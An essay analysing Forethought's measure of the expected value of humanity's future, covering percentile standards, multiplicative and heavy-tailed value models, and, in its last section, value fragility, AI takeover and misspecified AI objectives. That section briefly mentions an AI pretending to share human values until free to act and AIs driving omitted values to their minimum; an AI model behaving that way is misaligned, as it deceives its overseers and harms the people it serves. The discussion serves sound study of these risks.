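A reader of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* asked whether most of the value might lie in the best 0.01% of futures. The definition allows this, since a future can score above 1. If one future in 100,000 were a million times as good as a best feasible future, it alone would add 10 to F. MacAskill and Trammell treat 1 as the ceiling for F, which is reasonable only if the very best futures are not much better than the standard.

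A percentile also moves when the odds change. Suppose that survival is certain, that an ordinary future is worth 1 unit, and that a superb one is worth 1,000. If the chance of a superb future is one in 5,000, it sets the standard. The average is then about 1.2 units, and F is 0.0012. If the chance drops to one in 20,000, the average falls to about 1.05 units, but the ordinary future becomes the standard and F rises to 1.05. The world's prospects are worse, yet the score is almost 900 times higher. MacAskill and Trammell note that this can happen, and they keep the original standard fixed when calculating how an action would change F.

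The third possible standard is the future people would choose after ideal reflection. For someone who doubts that there are moral facts, reflection may be the only way to say which futures are better. But ranking futures doesn't determine how high in the ranking to set the standard, so this idea usually has to be combined with a percentile or a physical limit.

The measure can stand alone if the standard is whatever people would choose together from the futures open to them, but it gives different results. For example, two groups with linear views might each see no value in what the other wants to build. After reflection, they would agree to divide the galaxies equally. That future scores 1 against their joint choice. On either group's own view, it scores only 0.5 if that group had some realistic chance of getting everything.

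One attraction of relying on reflection is that nobody has to describe the ideal in advance. Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* recommends aiming for "viatopia", a society well placed to work out what is best and then achieve it. It would keep many futures possible and organize public debate so that better arguments win over time. This is a sensible goal for people who are unsure about ethics, but it is not a rival way to calculate F, because a viatopia's score would depend on the future it led to.

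### Whose probabilities set the percentile

A percentile requires a probability distribution, and Forethought has described the distribution it uses in two ways. The supplement to the series sets the standard at the 99.99th percentile of "your" distribution, so the standard varies from person to person, which makes estimates harder to compare. Suppose one forecaster thinks humanity has a one-in-1,000 chance of ever settling other galaxies, and another thinks the chance is one in 100,000. On a linear view, the first measures every future against a civilization of many galaxies, and the second against something far smaller. The second forecaster could therefore report a much higher F despite being more pessimistic.

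Forethought's more careful definition, following Lukas Finnveden and co-authors, uses the probabilities of an observer who knows much more than we do but still can't predict chaotic processes, where tiny differences lead to very different results. This gives everyone the same standard to estimate, although nobody knows exactly what it is.

The observer can't be omniscient, because a percentile is useful only if more than one future is possible as far as the observer knows. Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that if the laws of physics are deterministic, the future that actually happens has a probability of 1 at all times. An observer who knew this probability would have only one future in their distribution. That future would be at every percentile, including the 99.99th, so it would score 1 however bleak it was, as long as it was better than extinction.

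Partial knowledge has a similar effect, in that better information moves F toward 1 without improving the future. Suppose two groups have an even chance of controlling the future, and the first would create a future worth 1 and the second a future worth 0.01. An observer who can't tell which will win puts F at 0.505. If the observer knows that the second group will win, its mediocre future is the only one left and becomes the standard, so F is 1. F is also 1 if the observer knows that the first group will win.

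The definition therefore has to specify which facts the observer knows. Greaves faces the same problem in defining existential catastrophe, and considers, as one option, using the chances that appear in ordinary descriptions of large-scale events. In this sense, a fair coin has a one-half chance of landing heads even if its path is strictly determined. President Kennedy's estimate that the chance of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis was between one in three and even may refer to the same kind of chance. But it isn't obvious which of the many levels of description between particle physics and politics to use. An observer who knew the psychology of every powerful person might see far fewer possible futures than one who knew only general facts about governments and markets.

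### A floor of one in ten thousand

The percentile standard has a simple mathematical consequence. By definition, there is at least a one-in-ten-thousand chance of a future worth 1 or more. If no future is worth less than zero, the others can't pull the average below what these futures contribute, so

expected value ≥ 0.0001 × 1 = 0.0001.

The best futures all involve survival, so F can't be below 0.0001 either. Its minimum is slightly higher because the percentile covers all futures, including those in which humanity dies out, while F averages only over those in which humanity survives. The minimum is therefore 0.0001 divided by S, the probability of survival. With S at 80%, F must be at least 0.0001 ÷ 0.8 = 0.000125.

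This holds whether the probabilities come from an ordinary forecaster or from Forethought's well-informed observer, as long as the same probabilities determine both the standard and the average. The floor's value is a matter of convention, and would be 0.001 if Forethought had chosen the 99.9th percentile. The choice of percentile also affects estimates from models that multiply several factors together.

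The floor applies to the average, not to each future. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia around a single star is worth about 10⁻²². If all but one in ten thousand futures turned out that way, F would still be at least 0.0001, and almost all of it would come from the exceptions. Someone who reports an F of 0.0001 may therefore expect almost every future to be worth far less.

MacAskill's old estimate of under 1% is consistent with the floor. An estimate of one in a million would fall below it, which is possible only if some futures are worse than extinction. In that case there is no floor, because bad futures can subtract more than the best futures add. For example, a one-in-1,000 chance of a future worth −1 would subtract 0.001, ten times the minimum contribution of the best futures (0.0001).

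If F is measured against the physical maximum, it has no such limit, even if nothing is worse than extinction. The laws of physics may permit a perfect arrangement of every reachable galaxy that has less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of happening. F could then be arbitrarily small. An estimate of one in a million could be coherent when measured against the physical maximum but impossible when measured against the 99.99th percentile.

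### When a happy world counts as non-survival

The bottom of the scale needs a precise definition too. Another comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* was that extinction after a million pleasant years should be worth more than a violent end tomorrow. MacAskill agreed that the essay should at least have said "near-term extinction". Greaves avoids the problem by defining the value of humanity's future as what the world would lose if humanity died out immediately and painlessly.

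A harder problem is that, on a linear view, Forethought's 0.1-point rule counts common-sense utopia as non-survival if it becomes permanent this century. If a world government permanently limited humanity to a happy life around the Sun in 2090, that would count as non-survival, but if the future stayed open until the government did this in 2110, humanity would have survived with a very low score.

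The classification also depends on ethics. Suppose there is a 20% chance of extinction this century, a 30% chance that humanity will permanently settle into common-sense utopia by 2100, and a 50% chance that the future stays open. Two people who agree on these chances could still disagree about S, the probability of survival. Someone with a linear view would put S at 50%, while someone with a bounded view on which common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 would put it at 80%.

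It would therefore be a mistake to use a forecast of human extinction as S. Extinction might not even count as non-survival under the rule. Forethought thinks that if a pandemic killed every human but spared other animals, another species would more likely than not develop a civilization before the Earth became uninhabitable. Life from Earth could then still make a large difference to the universe.

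MacAskill and Trammell considered dividing futures by whether humans stay in control, which would count common-sense utopia as survival. They rejected this because the boundary is blurry and because a future that humans don't control could still have considerable value. The two-factor formula only works if such a future is worth roughly zero.

Greaves discusses a definition on which an existential catastrophe is an event that destroys a large fraction, perhaps 50% or 90%, of the value we could previously expect from humanity's future. This definition measures the loss against our prospects before the event rather than against an ideal future. If an event lowers those prospects from 0.0005 to 0.0004, only a fifth of their value is lost, so the event is not an existential catastrophe in this sense, even though both numbers are near zero by Forethought's rule.

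But a common-sense utopia could still count as a catastrophe. If our current prospects are worth 0.08, an event that permanently limited humanity to one star would destroy almost all of that value on a linear view, and Greaves's definition would also count it as a catastrophe. This strange result comes mostly from linearity, and adjusting the 0.1-point threshold would not remove it. Forecasters could at least avoid confusion by giving a separate probability for small but happy permanent worlds.

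### Allowing for aliens

Human survival adds less to the universe if aliens would otherwise have put the same galaxies to good use. MacAskill and Trammell adjust F for this possibility, starting from three quantities:

- f is the expected value of our future before allowing for aliens;
- f* is the value of a best feasible future, also before allowing for aliens;
- A is the expected fraction of our resources that aliens would use if we didn't exist.

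They assume that humans and aliens would split evenly whatever both could have used, that both would on average use resources equally well, and that value is linear. Humanity then takes A/2 of the resources away from aliens, who would have created fA/2 with them. Subtracting this loss from both the expected future and the best one gives

F = (f − fA/2) / (f* − fA/2).

In the earlier example, the human future was worth 0.1, aliens would otherwise use half of the resources, and the loss was 0.025. If f* is 1, subtracting that loss from both the expected value and the best gives F = 0.075 ÷ 0.975 ≈ 0.077, down from 0.1. F falls because the loss is a quarter of the expected value but only a fortieth of the best.

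The formula seems to understate the effect because it subtracts what the aliens lose to us when we split the resources, but not what we lose to them. If A were 1, aliens would use everything we would have used, and just as well, so our survival should add nothing on average, but the formula still gives 0.05 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Subtracting both losses changes the numerator to f(1 − A), which is zero when A is 1, and the denominator to f*(1 − A/2) − fA/2. In the original example, F is then 0.05 ÷ 0.725 ≈ 0.069.

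Aliens also affect how to classify an AI takeover. If a misaligned AI filled space with worthless structures, it would displace aliens who might have created something good. The outcome could be far below zero, in which case the 0.1-point rule would count it as survival. To avoid that classification, MacAskill and Trammell suggest using such a takeover as the zero point when comparing work on F with work to prevent takeover.

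They say that aliens still lower F on this measure, but that doesn't follow from their assumptions. If the AI would spread as far as humans and displace the same aliens, the loss occurs in both futures and cancels out, so F goes back to f/f*, which is 0.1 in the example. The adjustment for aliens still matters when the alternative to human survival is an empty Earth.

### If some futures can't be compared

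All three standards assume that we can rank futures and say how much better one is than another. Many people will doubt this. A galaxy of blissful minds and a galaxy of artists and scientists might both be magnificent, even though neither is better and they aren't exactly equal. If the best futures are like this, there may be no single future at the 99.99th percentile, just several that can't be ranked against one another.

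Incomparability doesn't always prevent measurement. Forethought cites the philosopher Erik Carlson, who has shown that some views with incomparable outcomes still allow statements about how many times better one thing is than another. Where exact values aren't available, a range may be. Suppose someone is sure that a guaranteed pleasant future is better than a 10% chance of a particular best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, and worse than a 90% chance, but can't compare it with any chance in between. It is then reasonable to place the pleasant future's value between 0.1 and 0.9. If half of all surviving futures are like this and half are worth nothing, F is between 0.05 and 0.45. This range is wide, but it excludes both MacAskill's estimate from 2022 and Soares's 95%.

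Some views only rank futures, with no measure of how much better one is than another. F is undefined on such views, but we can still ask how likely the future is to be at least as good as common-sense utopia, and whether an action would make that more likely. Someone else might object only to averaging values by their probabilities. Greaves says her definitions work equally well with another way of valuing uncertain prospects. The size of the loss could change, but the question would still make sense.

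The most radical objection is that no future is impartially better or worse than another. MacAskill suspects that even people who hold this view will need some substitute for the idea, since they would presumably call a trillion tortured people a worse prospect than a billion slightly unhappy ones. That argument supports comparisons in extreme cases, but it doesn't show that anyone can tell a future worth 0.07 from one worth 0.2.

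## Whether value multiplies across factors and how heavy its tail is

Even if we can place every future on one scale, anyone who expects a low F has to explain why ordinary futures would score so low. Forethought gives two explanations that we can quantify. One is that the things that make a future good multiply together, so a single bad failure removes most of the value. The other is that the best ways of using matter and energy may be many times better than the usual ones. Either explanation can bring F down to a few percent, but only under assumptions that nobody has been able to check.

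### Five factors multiplied together

Total utilitarianism is the simplest case of multiplication, because it values a population at the number of beings times their average wellbeing. On this view, a civilization that fills billions of galaxies achieves almost none of the value it could if its members have lives barely worth living. Forethought suggests that value may also multiply on views less concerned with size, since goods like happiness, autonomy and diversity complement one another. A happy population could fall far short of the ideal if its members were free but all alike, or diverse but without autonomy.

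In one example, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.021 because one score is close to zero.

Forethought's toy model applies this to all possible futures at once. Value is the product of N factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the score on one factor tells us nothing about the others. Each factor averages 0.5. With independent factors, the average of the product equals the product of the averages:

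average value = 0.5ᴺ = 2⁻ᴺ

Every extra factor therefore halves the average. Suppose there are five, which might include the treatment of digital minds and the size of the population. The model then gives these values:

| Point in the distribution | Value |
|---|---:|
| Median | 0.009 |
| Average | 0.031 |
| 75th percentile | 0.034 |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.48 |
| 99.99th percentile | 0.64 |

The average is more than three times the median because a few very good futures pull it up. Forethought calls the 99.9th percentile "best feasible" in this example, but its own definition uses the 99.99th, which gives

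F = 0.031 ÷ 0.64 ≈ 0.05.

A mostly-great future has to be worth more than half of 0.64, or 0.32. Only about 0.6% of futures are, or one in 160.

An F of 5% is at the bottom of MacAskill's range of 5–10%. The agreement means little, because the choice of five factors is only illustrative. Three factors would give an F of about 14%, and ten would give 0.9%.

### How much the assumptions matter

The model's other assumptions matter at least as much as the number of factors. The table below shows results for five factors under different assumptions about how they vary or combine.

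| Assumption | Average value | 99.99th percentile | F | Chance of a mostly-great future |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Independent, 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.031 | 0.64 | 0.05 | 0.6% |
| Perfectly correlated, 0 to 1, multiplied | 0.167 | 1.00 | 0.17 | 13% |
| Independent, 0.8 to 1, multiplied | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.64 | 95% |
| Independent, 0 to 1, averaged | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 62% |

With perfect correlation, a civilization gets the same score u on every factor, so its value is u⁵. The average of u⁵ between 0 and 1 is 1/6, more than five times the original figure.

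Some positive correlation between the factors seems likely, because people who think hard about what they owe to digital minds would probably also think hard about population size, and good institutions for settling one moral question should help with others. But factors can also be negatively correlated. A society obsessed with efficiency might support far more minds by making them all alike, which would raise the score for size and lower the score for diversity. Negative correlation of this kind would push the average below 0.031.

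The range of each factor has an even larger effect. Someone who expects wealth and good advice to prevent any terrible mistake might put every factor between 0.8 and 1. The average is then 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59, and nearly every future is mostly great, even though the factors are still independent and multiplied together. Multiplication therefore makes F low only if some factors are likely to go badly wrong.

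In the last row, a good score on one factor can make up for a bad score on another, and the average stays at 0.5 however many factors there are. Real goods probably lie between this case and strict multiplication. More art could partly make up for less scientific discovery, but neither could make up for having no one able to enjoy them.

The factors may also depend on a common cause. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a careful civilization whose factors all fall between 0.8 and 1, and an 80% chance of a careless one that follows the original model. The average value is then 0.2 × 0.59 + 0.8 × 0.031 ≈ 0.14. The 99.99th percentile is about 0.89, so F is about 0.16. More than four-fifths of that comes from the careful civilization, so F depends mostly on how likely the civilization is to be careful.

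Forethought supports the view that value multiplies across factors with two comparisons. The first is personal wealth, which is roughly lognormal (its logarithm follows a bell curve), as one would expect when many separate influences multiply. People who want to be rich and do well on every influence, including luck, can end up hundreds of times wealthier than people who do well on most of them.

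The second is individual wellbeing. Someone may have good friends, a comfortable home and a satisfying job, but also severe depression. Forethought thinks this person's overall wellbeing might be much closer to that of a typical life than of an exceptionally good one.

The wealth comparison shows how something people use to get what they want can come to vary so widely, but not how the goods that matter in themselves combine. The depression example is closer to that question and quite convincing, because depression stops people from enjoying everything else. Other shortfalls don't work this way. For example, a small income does not obviously reduce what someone gets from a loving family by the same proportion.

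### Negative factors and hundreds of factors

A more basic problem is that the model excludes negative values, and so excludes the futures of vast suffering that pessimists worry about most. Suppose one of the five factors is average wellbeing, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. Its average is zero, so the average value of the future is also zero, whatever the averages of the other four factors. If wellbeing instead ranges from −0.2 to 1, its average is 0.4, and the average value of the future is 0.4 × 0.5⁴ = 0.025.

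Only one factor can safely take negative values. If two could, a future that scored negative on both would count as good, since the product of two negative numbers is positive. A negative factor also reverses the effect of the others, so a miserable civilization gets worse as it gets larger.

Another objection is that five factors may be far too few. Forethought lists many separate moral questions and says the list is far from complete. With 200 independent factors, the average would be 2⁻²⁰⁰, or about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹, of a perfect future, which is hard to take seriously as a forecast.

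F first falls and then rises as the number of factors grows, because the standard falls too. It reaches a low of about 0.08% at around 35 to 40 factors, then climbs to about 10% at 100 and above 1 at 120. At 200 factors it is in the hundreds of thousands, and almost all of the average comes from futures far better than the 99.99th percentile, each of which is extremely unlikely. The model is no longer useful at that point, since it makes the expected future hundreds of thousands of times as good as a "best feasible" one.

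There is also no natural way to count factors. We could treat wellbeing as one factor or divide it into pleasure, friendship and knowledge. If each part ranges from 0 to 1, this division alone cuts the average to a quarter of what it was.

A long list of moral questions doesn't have to produce a tiny estimate, though, because most of them might matter only slightly. With 200 factors that each range from 0.99 to 1, the average product is 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. To defend a very low estimate, one would need to identify several questions on which a wrong answer could destroy most of the value, and show that civilization might well get them wrong independently.

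### When the best uses of resources are far better than the rest

The second route to a low F starts with how much value a civilization gets from each unit of matter and energy. Forethought argues that on a linear view, where each region contributes separately to the total, some arrangement of resources must produce the most value per unit. The best future would repeat it as often as possible. This arrangement might be a whole planet with a long history, or a tiny computer that produces a moment of simple bliss.

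If value per unit of resources is heavy-tailed, the best arrangements are far better than nearly all the others. A civilization could then use every galaxy for something pleasant and still waste most of its potential. This matters most on a linear view, because on a bounded view the civilization could make up for the inefficiency by using more resources.

Heavy tails are common in other domains, and Forethought cites wealth, city size, the popularity of creative works and scientific citations as examples. The best-studied case that directly concerns doing good is global health. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, compared cost-effectiveness estimates for 108 health programs in developing countries. The estimates used the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is roughly a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

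Per $1,000 spent, the least effective program prevented 0.02 DALYs, the median program prevented 5, and the most effective prevented 300. The best program was therefore 60 times as effective as the median and 15,000 times as effective as the worst. If every program had received the same amount of money, the top fifth would have produced 80% of the benefit.

*How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* (2023), a later review by the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, found similar patterns in education, social policy and climate policy. In the larger datasets it covered, the top 2.5% of programs were on average 8 to 20 times as cost-effective as the mean and roughly 20 to 200 times as cost-effective as the median.

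### The lognormal calculation

We can estimate what spreads of this size would mean for F if the value of the future followed a lognormal distribution. Let m be the mean of the logarithm of value and s its standard deviation. The average value is then exp(m + s²/2). A bell curve has one ten-thousandth of its area more than 3.72 standard deviations above the mean, so the 99.99th percentile is exp(m + 3.72s). Dividing the first by the second removes m:

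F = exp(s²/2 − 3.72s)

Doubling the spread s from 1 to 2 lowers F from about 4% to 0.4%. The next table applies the formula to the spreads that 80,000 Hours reported, converted from base-10 to natural logarithms.

| Programs compared | s | F if futures varied this much |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ways to get people to vote | 0.9 | 5% |
| Climate policies | 1.4 | 1.5% |
| US social policies with positive effects | 1.6 | 0.9% |
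| Health programs in developing countries | 2.2 | 0.3% |
| Public health programs in the UK | 2.6 | 0.2% |

These figures probably exaggerate the real differences. The programs that look best usually do so partly because of errors in their favor, so later estimates tend to be lower. In Ord's source, insecticide-treated bed nets prevent an estimated 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022, estimates from the charity evaluator GiveWell implied about 6, although some of that drop occurred because the best opportunities had already been used up.

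Outcomes measured in hindsight can also differ in ways that nobody could have predicted. 80,000 Hours compares this to a lottery, in which one ticket wins a fortune although all the tickets were equally good when people bought them.

After allowing for such problems, 80,000 Hours guesses that the top 2.5% of measurable programs are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean. On a lognormal distribution, 3 times corresponds to an s of about 0.5 and an F of about 17%, and 10 times to an s of about 1.3 and an F of about 2%. The uncorrected range of 8 to 20 times would give an F of 3% down to 0.5%. Including programs that are hard to measure, such as research and lobbying, might widen the spread again. Ord also accepts that the true differences may be smaller, but points out that even if the best program were ten times less effective than it seems and the worst ten times more effective, the best would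 still be 150 times better than the worst.

The lognormal formula allows unlimited value, although physics limits what a given amount of energy can do. The toy model with five factors caps value at 1. The logarithm of its value has a standard deviation of √5 ≈ 2.2, about the same as for the health programs. With that standard deviation, the formula would give an F of 0.3%, but the model gives 5% because of the cap.

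A lognormal variable can't be negative either, but about 19% of the US social policies made people worse off. Like the product model, the formula also stops making sense when the spread is very large. F falls to 0.1% at s = 3.7 and then rises, passing 1 at s = 7.4.

The formula also treats a whole civilization as one draw, as if everyone used their resources in the same way. Suppose instead that 1,000 groups own equal shares of space and that each group's use is an independent draw with s = 1. Good and bad draws largely cancel out, so every likely future is close to the average, and F is above 0.8. The groups choose no better than before, but the standard is lower because it would take an extraordinary coincidence for all of them to choose well. If the groups had more than a one-in-ten-thousand chance of agreeing on the best use, the standard would rise again and F would be much lower.

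The product model and the heavy-tail argument partly overlap as evidence. Forethought expects a heavy tail partly because the value of an arrangement may be the product of many dimensions. If those dimensions are the factors in the toy model, using both arguments to lower F would count the same consideration twice.

### A survey of intense experiences

How much experiences vary in value is more relevant here than how much health programs vary in the cost of achieving a familiar benefit. Forethought quotes Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, and Fyodor Dostoevsky, who said that a few seconds of the bliss before an epileptic seizure might be worth ten years of life. Forethought suspects that both were exaggerating.

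In *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) used an online survey to test the hypothesis that the most intense pleasures and pains people can have are at least 100 times as intense as the mildest. They asked people to recall their two most intense pleasures and two most intense pains, rate each from 0 to 10, and say how many times more intense the top one in each pair was than the second. After removing likely bots and careless answers, they had 97 respondents.

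Over half of respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. The median ratio was 2 for both pleasure and pain. If each step up from the mildest experience doubled the intensity, an experience about seven steps up would be 100 times as intense as the mildest. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people whose experiences followed either a lognormal distribution or an ordinary bell curve, and the lognormal simulation matched the survey answers better.

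This is weak evidence for an extreme range. People may exaggerate when they describe the best or worst moment of their lives, and some respondents gave mathematically inconsistent answers. More than 85% gave a ratio larger than their own 0-to-10 ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy think this may be because people squeeze their most extreme experiences into the top of the scale, but people may also be bad at judging ratios. The simulations don't settle how wide the range is, because the comparison rescaled every set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 and so tested the shape of the distribution, not the size of the ratios.

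Even perfect answers would have described only what humans can feel and remember. To estimate F, we would need to know how much value future minds could get from a unit of energy and which minds people would choose to create.

### The case for agnosticism

*Beyond Existential Risk* examines the heavy-tail argument more critically, under the name Extremity of the Best. This is the claim that ordinary good uses of resources are, on average, less than a thousandth as good as the very best uses. The very best uses are those at least 90% as efficient as the most efficient one. Ordinary good uses have positive value but less than 90% of the efficiency of the 99.9th percentile.

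MacAskill and Assadi argue that people choose how to use resources for a reason, so the fact that almost all possible arrangements of matter are worthless doesn't mean that almost all likely ones are.

They then say that the distribution must include negative values, which rules out a standard lognormal, and must have an upper limit set by physics. They also say it should have extra probability near the top, because some people will try to do as much good as they can, and a little near the bottom, because a few may try to do harm. These requirements don't determine how heavy the tail is, and a small change in its thickness can make extreme values much more or less likely.

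Experiments on perception give some reason to expect a light tail. Perceived brightness and loudness grow roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling adds about the same amount. Pleasure may work similarly. But MacAskill and Assadi note that this could be true within each kind of experience while the kinds differ enormously in value. Holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, and either could still be many orders of magnitude better than eating ice cream.

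MacAskill and Assadi also test the claim against intuitions about trade-offs. They compare two options. One is ten years in which every moment is as good as the best experience of your life. The other is three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Ten years is about 1,200 times as long as three days, so preferring the first option implies that the best possible experience is less than about 1,200 times as good as the best of your own. They think the first option is either better or at least not clearly worse.

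This may only show how hard it is to imagine the alternative. And if human pain is stronger than human pleasure only because of how people evolved, minds without that history might feel pleasure as intense as the worst human pain.

The claim is even harder to judge on other theories of wellbeing. If wellbeing means getting what one wants, we would have to know whether a being with much stronger desires gains more from satisfying them. If the appreciation of beauty is good in itself, we would have to compare an ordinary view of a sunset with the deepest possible appreciation of the most beautiful possible object. MacAskill and Assadi conclude that we should be agnostic.

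Forethought argues that someone unsure whether the tail is heavy should use a distribution with a heavy tail. 80,000 Hours explains that averaging a bell curve with a lognormal distribution only halves the lognormal's probability of extreme values, so the average still has a heavy tail.

*Beyond Existential Risk* shows that this reasoning can make the expected value of the best use grow without limit. Suppose we fix the value of ordinary goods and consider the possibility that the best use is 1,000 times as good. We should also consider that it might be 100,000 times as good, or ten billion times. If value rises by a larger factor than probability falls from each possibility to the next, each one adds more to the expected value than the one before, and the most extreme hypothesis we can think of always dominates. MacAskill and Assadi take this as a sign that the method gives too much weight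 to extreme possibilities.

The whole argument also assumes that copies of the best arrangement keep their full value, which the saturation view denies. MacAskill doesn't claim that people should simply accept the saturation view, but the view shows that a linear view of resources is one assumption among several.

Being agnostic about a thousandfold gap is still compatible with a low F, because a much smaller gap is enough. Suppose that, on average, a civilization puts a share q of its resources to the best use, and that everything else is 1/r as good. If the standard is a future that puts everything to the best use, then on a linear view

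F = q + (1 − q) ÷ r.

If q is 5%, F is about 0.15 when the gap r is 10 and about 0.05 when r is 1,000. Raising r to a million makes almost no further difference. If q is 50%, F is 0.55 when r is 10 and 0.50 when r is 1,000. Once the best use of resources is more than about ten times as good as the alternatives, the exact size of the gap matters less than the share of resources that goes to the best use. That share depends on the values of whoever or whatever controls the resources.

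## How much is lost if AI only approximately shares human values

Advanced AI may come to control most of civilization's resources, whether it takes them or people hand them over. Developers are unlikely to match its goals to human values exactly, so F could depend on how much value a small mismatch would lose. If an AI gets human values 99% right, the future might be worth 0.99 or almost nothing.

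The same loss of value determines whether a takeover by an approximately aligned AI, one whose goals overlap with human values but differ in some respects, counts as survival under Forethought's 0.1-point rule.

### The case that value is fragile

The best-known argument that getting human values slightly wrong would be disastrous is Yudkowsky's *Value is Fragile* (2009). Yudkowsky claims that the future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality in detail, along with the standards people use to revise that morality. He accepts that a good future may be strange, and if things go well, he expects a galactic civilization of beings whose pleasures and projects we could not understand. If the goals do not inherit human morality in this way, he expects something pointless, like a universe full of paperclips.

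He gives three examples of an AI that has almost all human values but lacks one. Without boredom, it might find the best possible experience and replay it forever. Without the idea that feelings should correspond to something real, it might feel that it was making discoveries and helping friends while doing neither. If it placed no value on conscious experience, it might make real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them.

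Yudkowsky argues that endless repetition would be a mistake only by human standards, so greater intelligence would not lead an AI to avoid it. Evolution happened to give people a desire for novelty for its own sake. Most other minds would explore only as much as their goals required, then repeat the best option they had found. An AI that wants paperclips would judge every change to itself by how many paperclips would result, so it would have no reason to start wanting something else.

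Yudkowsky claims that more than one omission would be fatal, not that every omission would be. He says the full argument relies on about three-quarters of his earlier blog posts, so the essay states its conclusion more than it proves it.

How bad the examples are depends on one's moral view. A hedonist could regard the first two futures as close to ideal, because bliss is just as valuable to a hedonist when it is repeated or deluded, and only the third as a total loss. Someone with an objective-list view could see all three as nearly worthless. The examples also all remove a value completely, but even if total value is the product of several factors, lowering one from 1 to 0.9 reduces the total by only a tenth.

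### What happens to the things a goal leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a formal version of the claim about omitted values. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. The attributes compete for shared resources, so beyond some point raising one means lowering another. The person gives an AI a goal that leaves out at least one attribute. The AI pursues that goal until it gets the highest possible score, or forever if there is no highest score.

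An AI whose objective omits some attributes that people value will lower those attributes whenever doing so helps its objective even slightly. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the wellbeing of the community, and total value is the sum of the four. Attention is limited, so the squares of the four numbers can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the AI to maximize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. Suppose those two start at 1 each, the other two start at 7 each, and the AI changes the members of each pair equally:

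| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | AI's score | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The AI is helpful until all four attributes reach 5, the best possible state, and harmful after that. The last step is especially wasteful, raising the AI's score by 1% while lowering the true value by 12%. But the final state is still worth 71% of the best one, even though the AI's goal left out half of what the designers cared about.

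Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no such limit, so total value can fall below any given level. Roughly, the conditions are that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or very bad, and that at least one attribute left out of the AI's objective can fall very low.

A second example, also with made-up numbers, shows how much depends on that lower limit. Suppose a civilization divides 10 units of resources between knowledge and wellbeing, and a level x of either is worth 1 − 2⁻ˣ. Each extra unit adds half as much value as the one before. Negative levels quickly become terrible, with −1 worth −1 and −5 worth −31. Negative wellbeing might mean that digital minds do research in misery, which frees resources for more knowledge.

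| How the AI treats wellbeing | Knowledge | Wellbeing | Total value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gives it the same weight as knowledge | 5 | 5 | 1.94 |
| Gives it half the weight | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.93 |
| Gives it a thousandth of the weight | 9.98 | 0.02 | 1.01 |
| Ignores it, and it can't fall below 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ignores it, and it can fall to −5 | 15 | −5 | −30 |
| Ignores it, and it can fall to −10 | 20 | −10 | −1,022 |

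If misery is impossible, an AI that ignores wellbeing loses about half of the achievable value. If misery is possible, the result can be far worse than an empty universe. But giving wellbeing even a thousandth of the weight prevents this, because the harm grows so fast that an AI that barely cares about it will still stop near zero. The theorem applies to goals that leave something out entirely, and doesn't show that an AI with slightly wrong priorities would be a disaster.

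### Whether training would leave something out

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts argues that omitting a value is the wrong kind of error to worry about. Human faces are also "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose looks nothing like a normal one. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but image generators trained on many photographs almost never do. In her view, a person writing down human values from memory might similarly forget boredom, but an AI that learned values from a huge number of examples would be more likely to get everything roughly right.

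Grace adds that human values span a region rather than a single point. People's values would probably differ somewhat even after long reflection, and one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. Putting an AI with values in that region in charge would be no worse, on average, than putting some other human in charge. She grants that this could still be a huge loss for anyone whose own ideal future is far better than other people's, but that problem isn't specific to AI.

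She also has trouble describing a slight error that would be catastrophic. Giving satisfaction a little more weight than joy doesn't sound like a moral disaster, even across the whole cosmos. One of her own candidates sounds much worse. In it, an AI has every human value but misunderstands one of them. It might notice how rarely people change things, infer that they want everything kept as it is, and crush any attempt at improvement.

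Misunderstandings about what counts as valuable are the hardest to dismiss. Suppose an AI wants to create as much happiness as possible, but its idea of happiness also covers computer programs that only behave as if they were happy. If those programs take slightly fewer resources to run than conscious minds, the AI will fill the galaxies with them. A hedonist would consider that future worthless, although the AI's goal differed from the hedonist's only on a technical question about consciousness. If the programs were conscious but had a tenth of the possible happiness per unit of energy, the future would be worth a tenth as much as the best achievable one. How much value such an error loses depends on how much better the best use of resources is than the second-best, which nobody knows.

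The comparison with faces is less reassuring here. An image generator produces typical faces, and people can see at once whether it has succeeded. But an AI looking for the best use of a galaxy would search for an extreme case, far from any example in its training, and people might not recognize a mistake. Grace herself mentions that training could also produce an AI that only pretends to share human values until it is free to act. Its real goals could be almost anything.

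Small differences in values might not last, since an AI and its makers could come to agree after enough reflection, as some people expect humans to do. But the arguments against convergence among humans apply at least as strongly to an AI, which has no shared evolutionary history with people to draw its values toward theirs.

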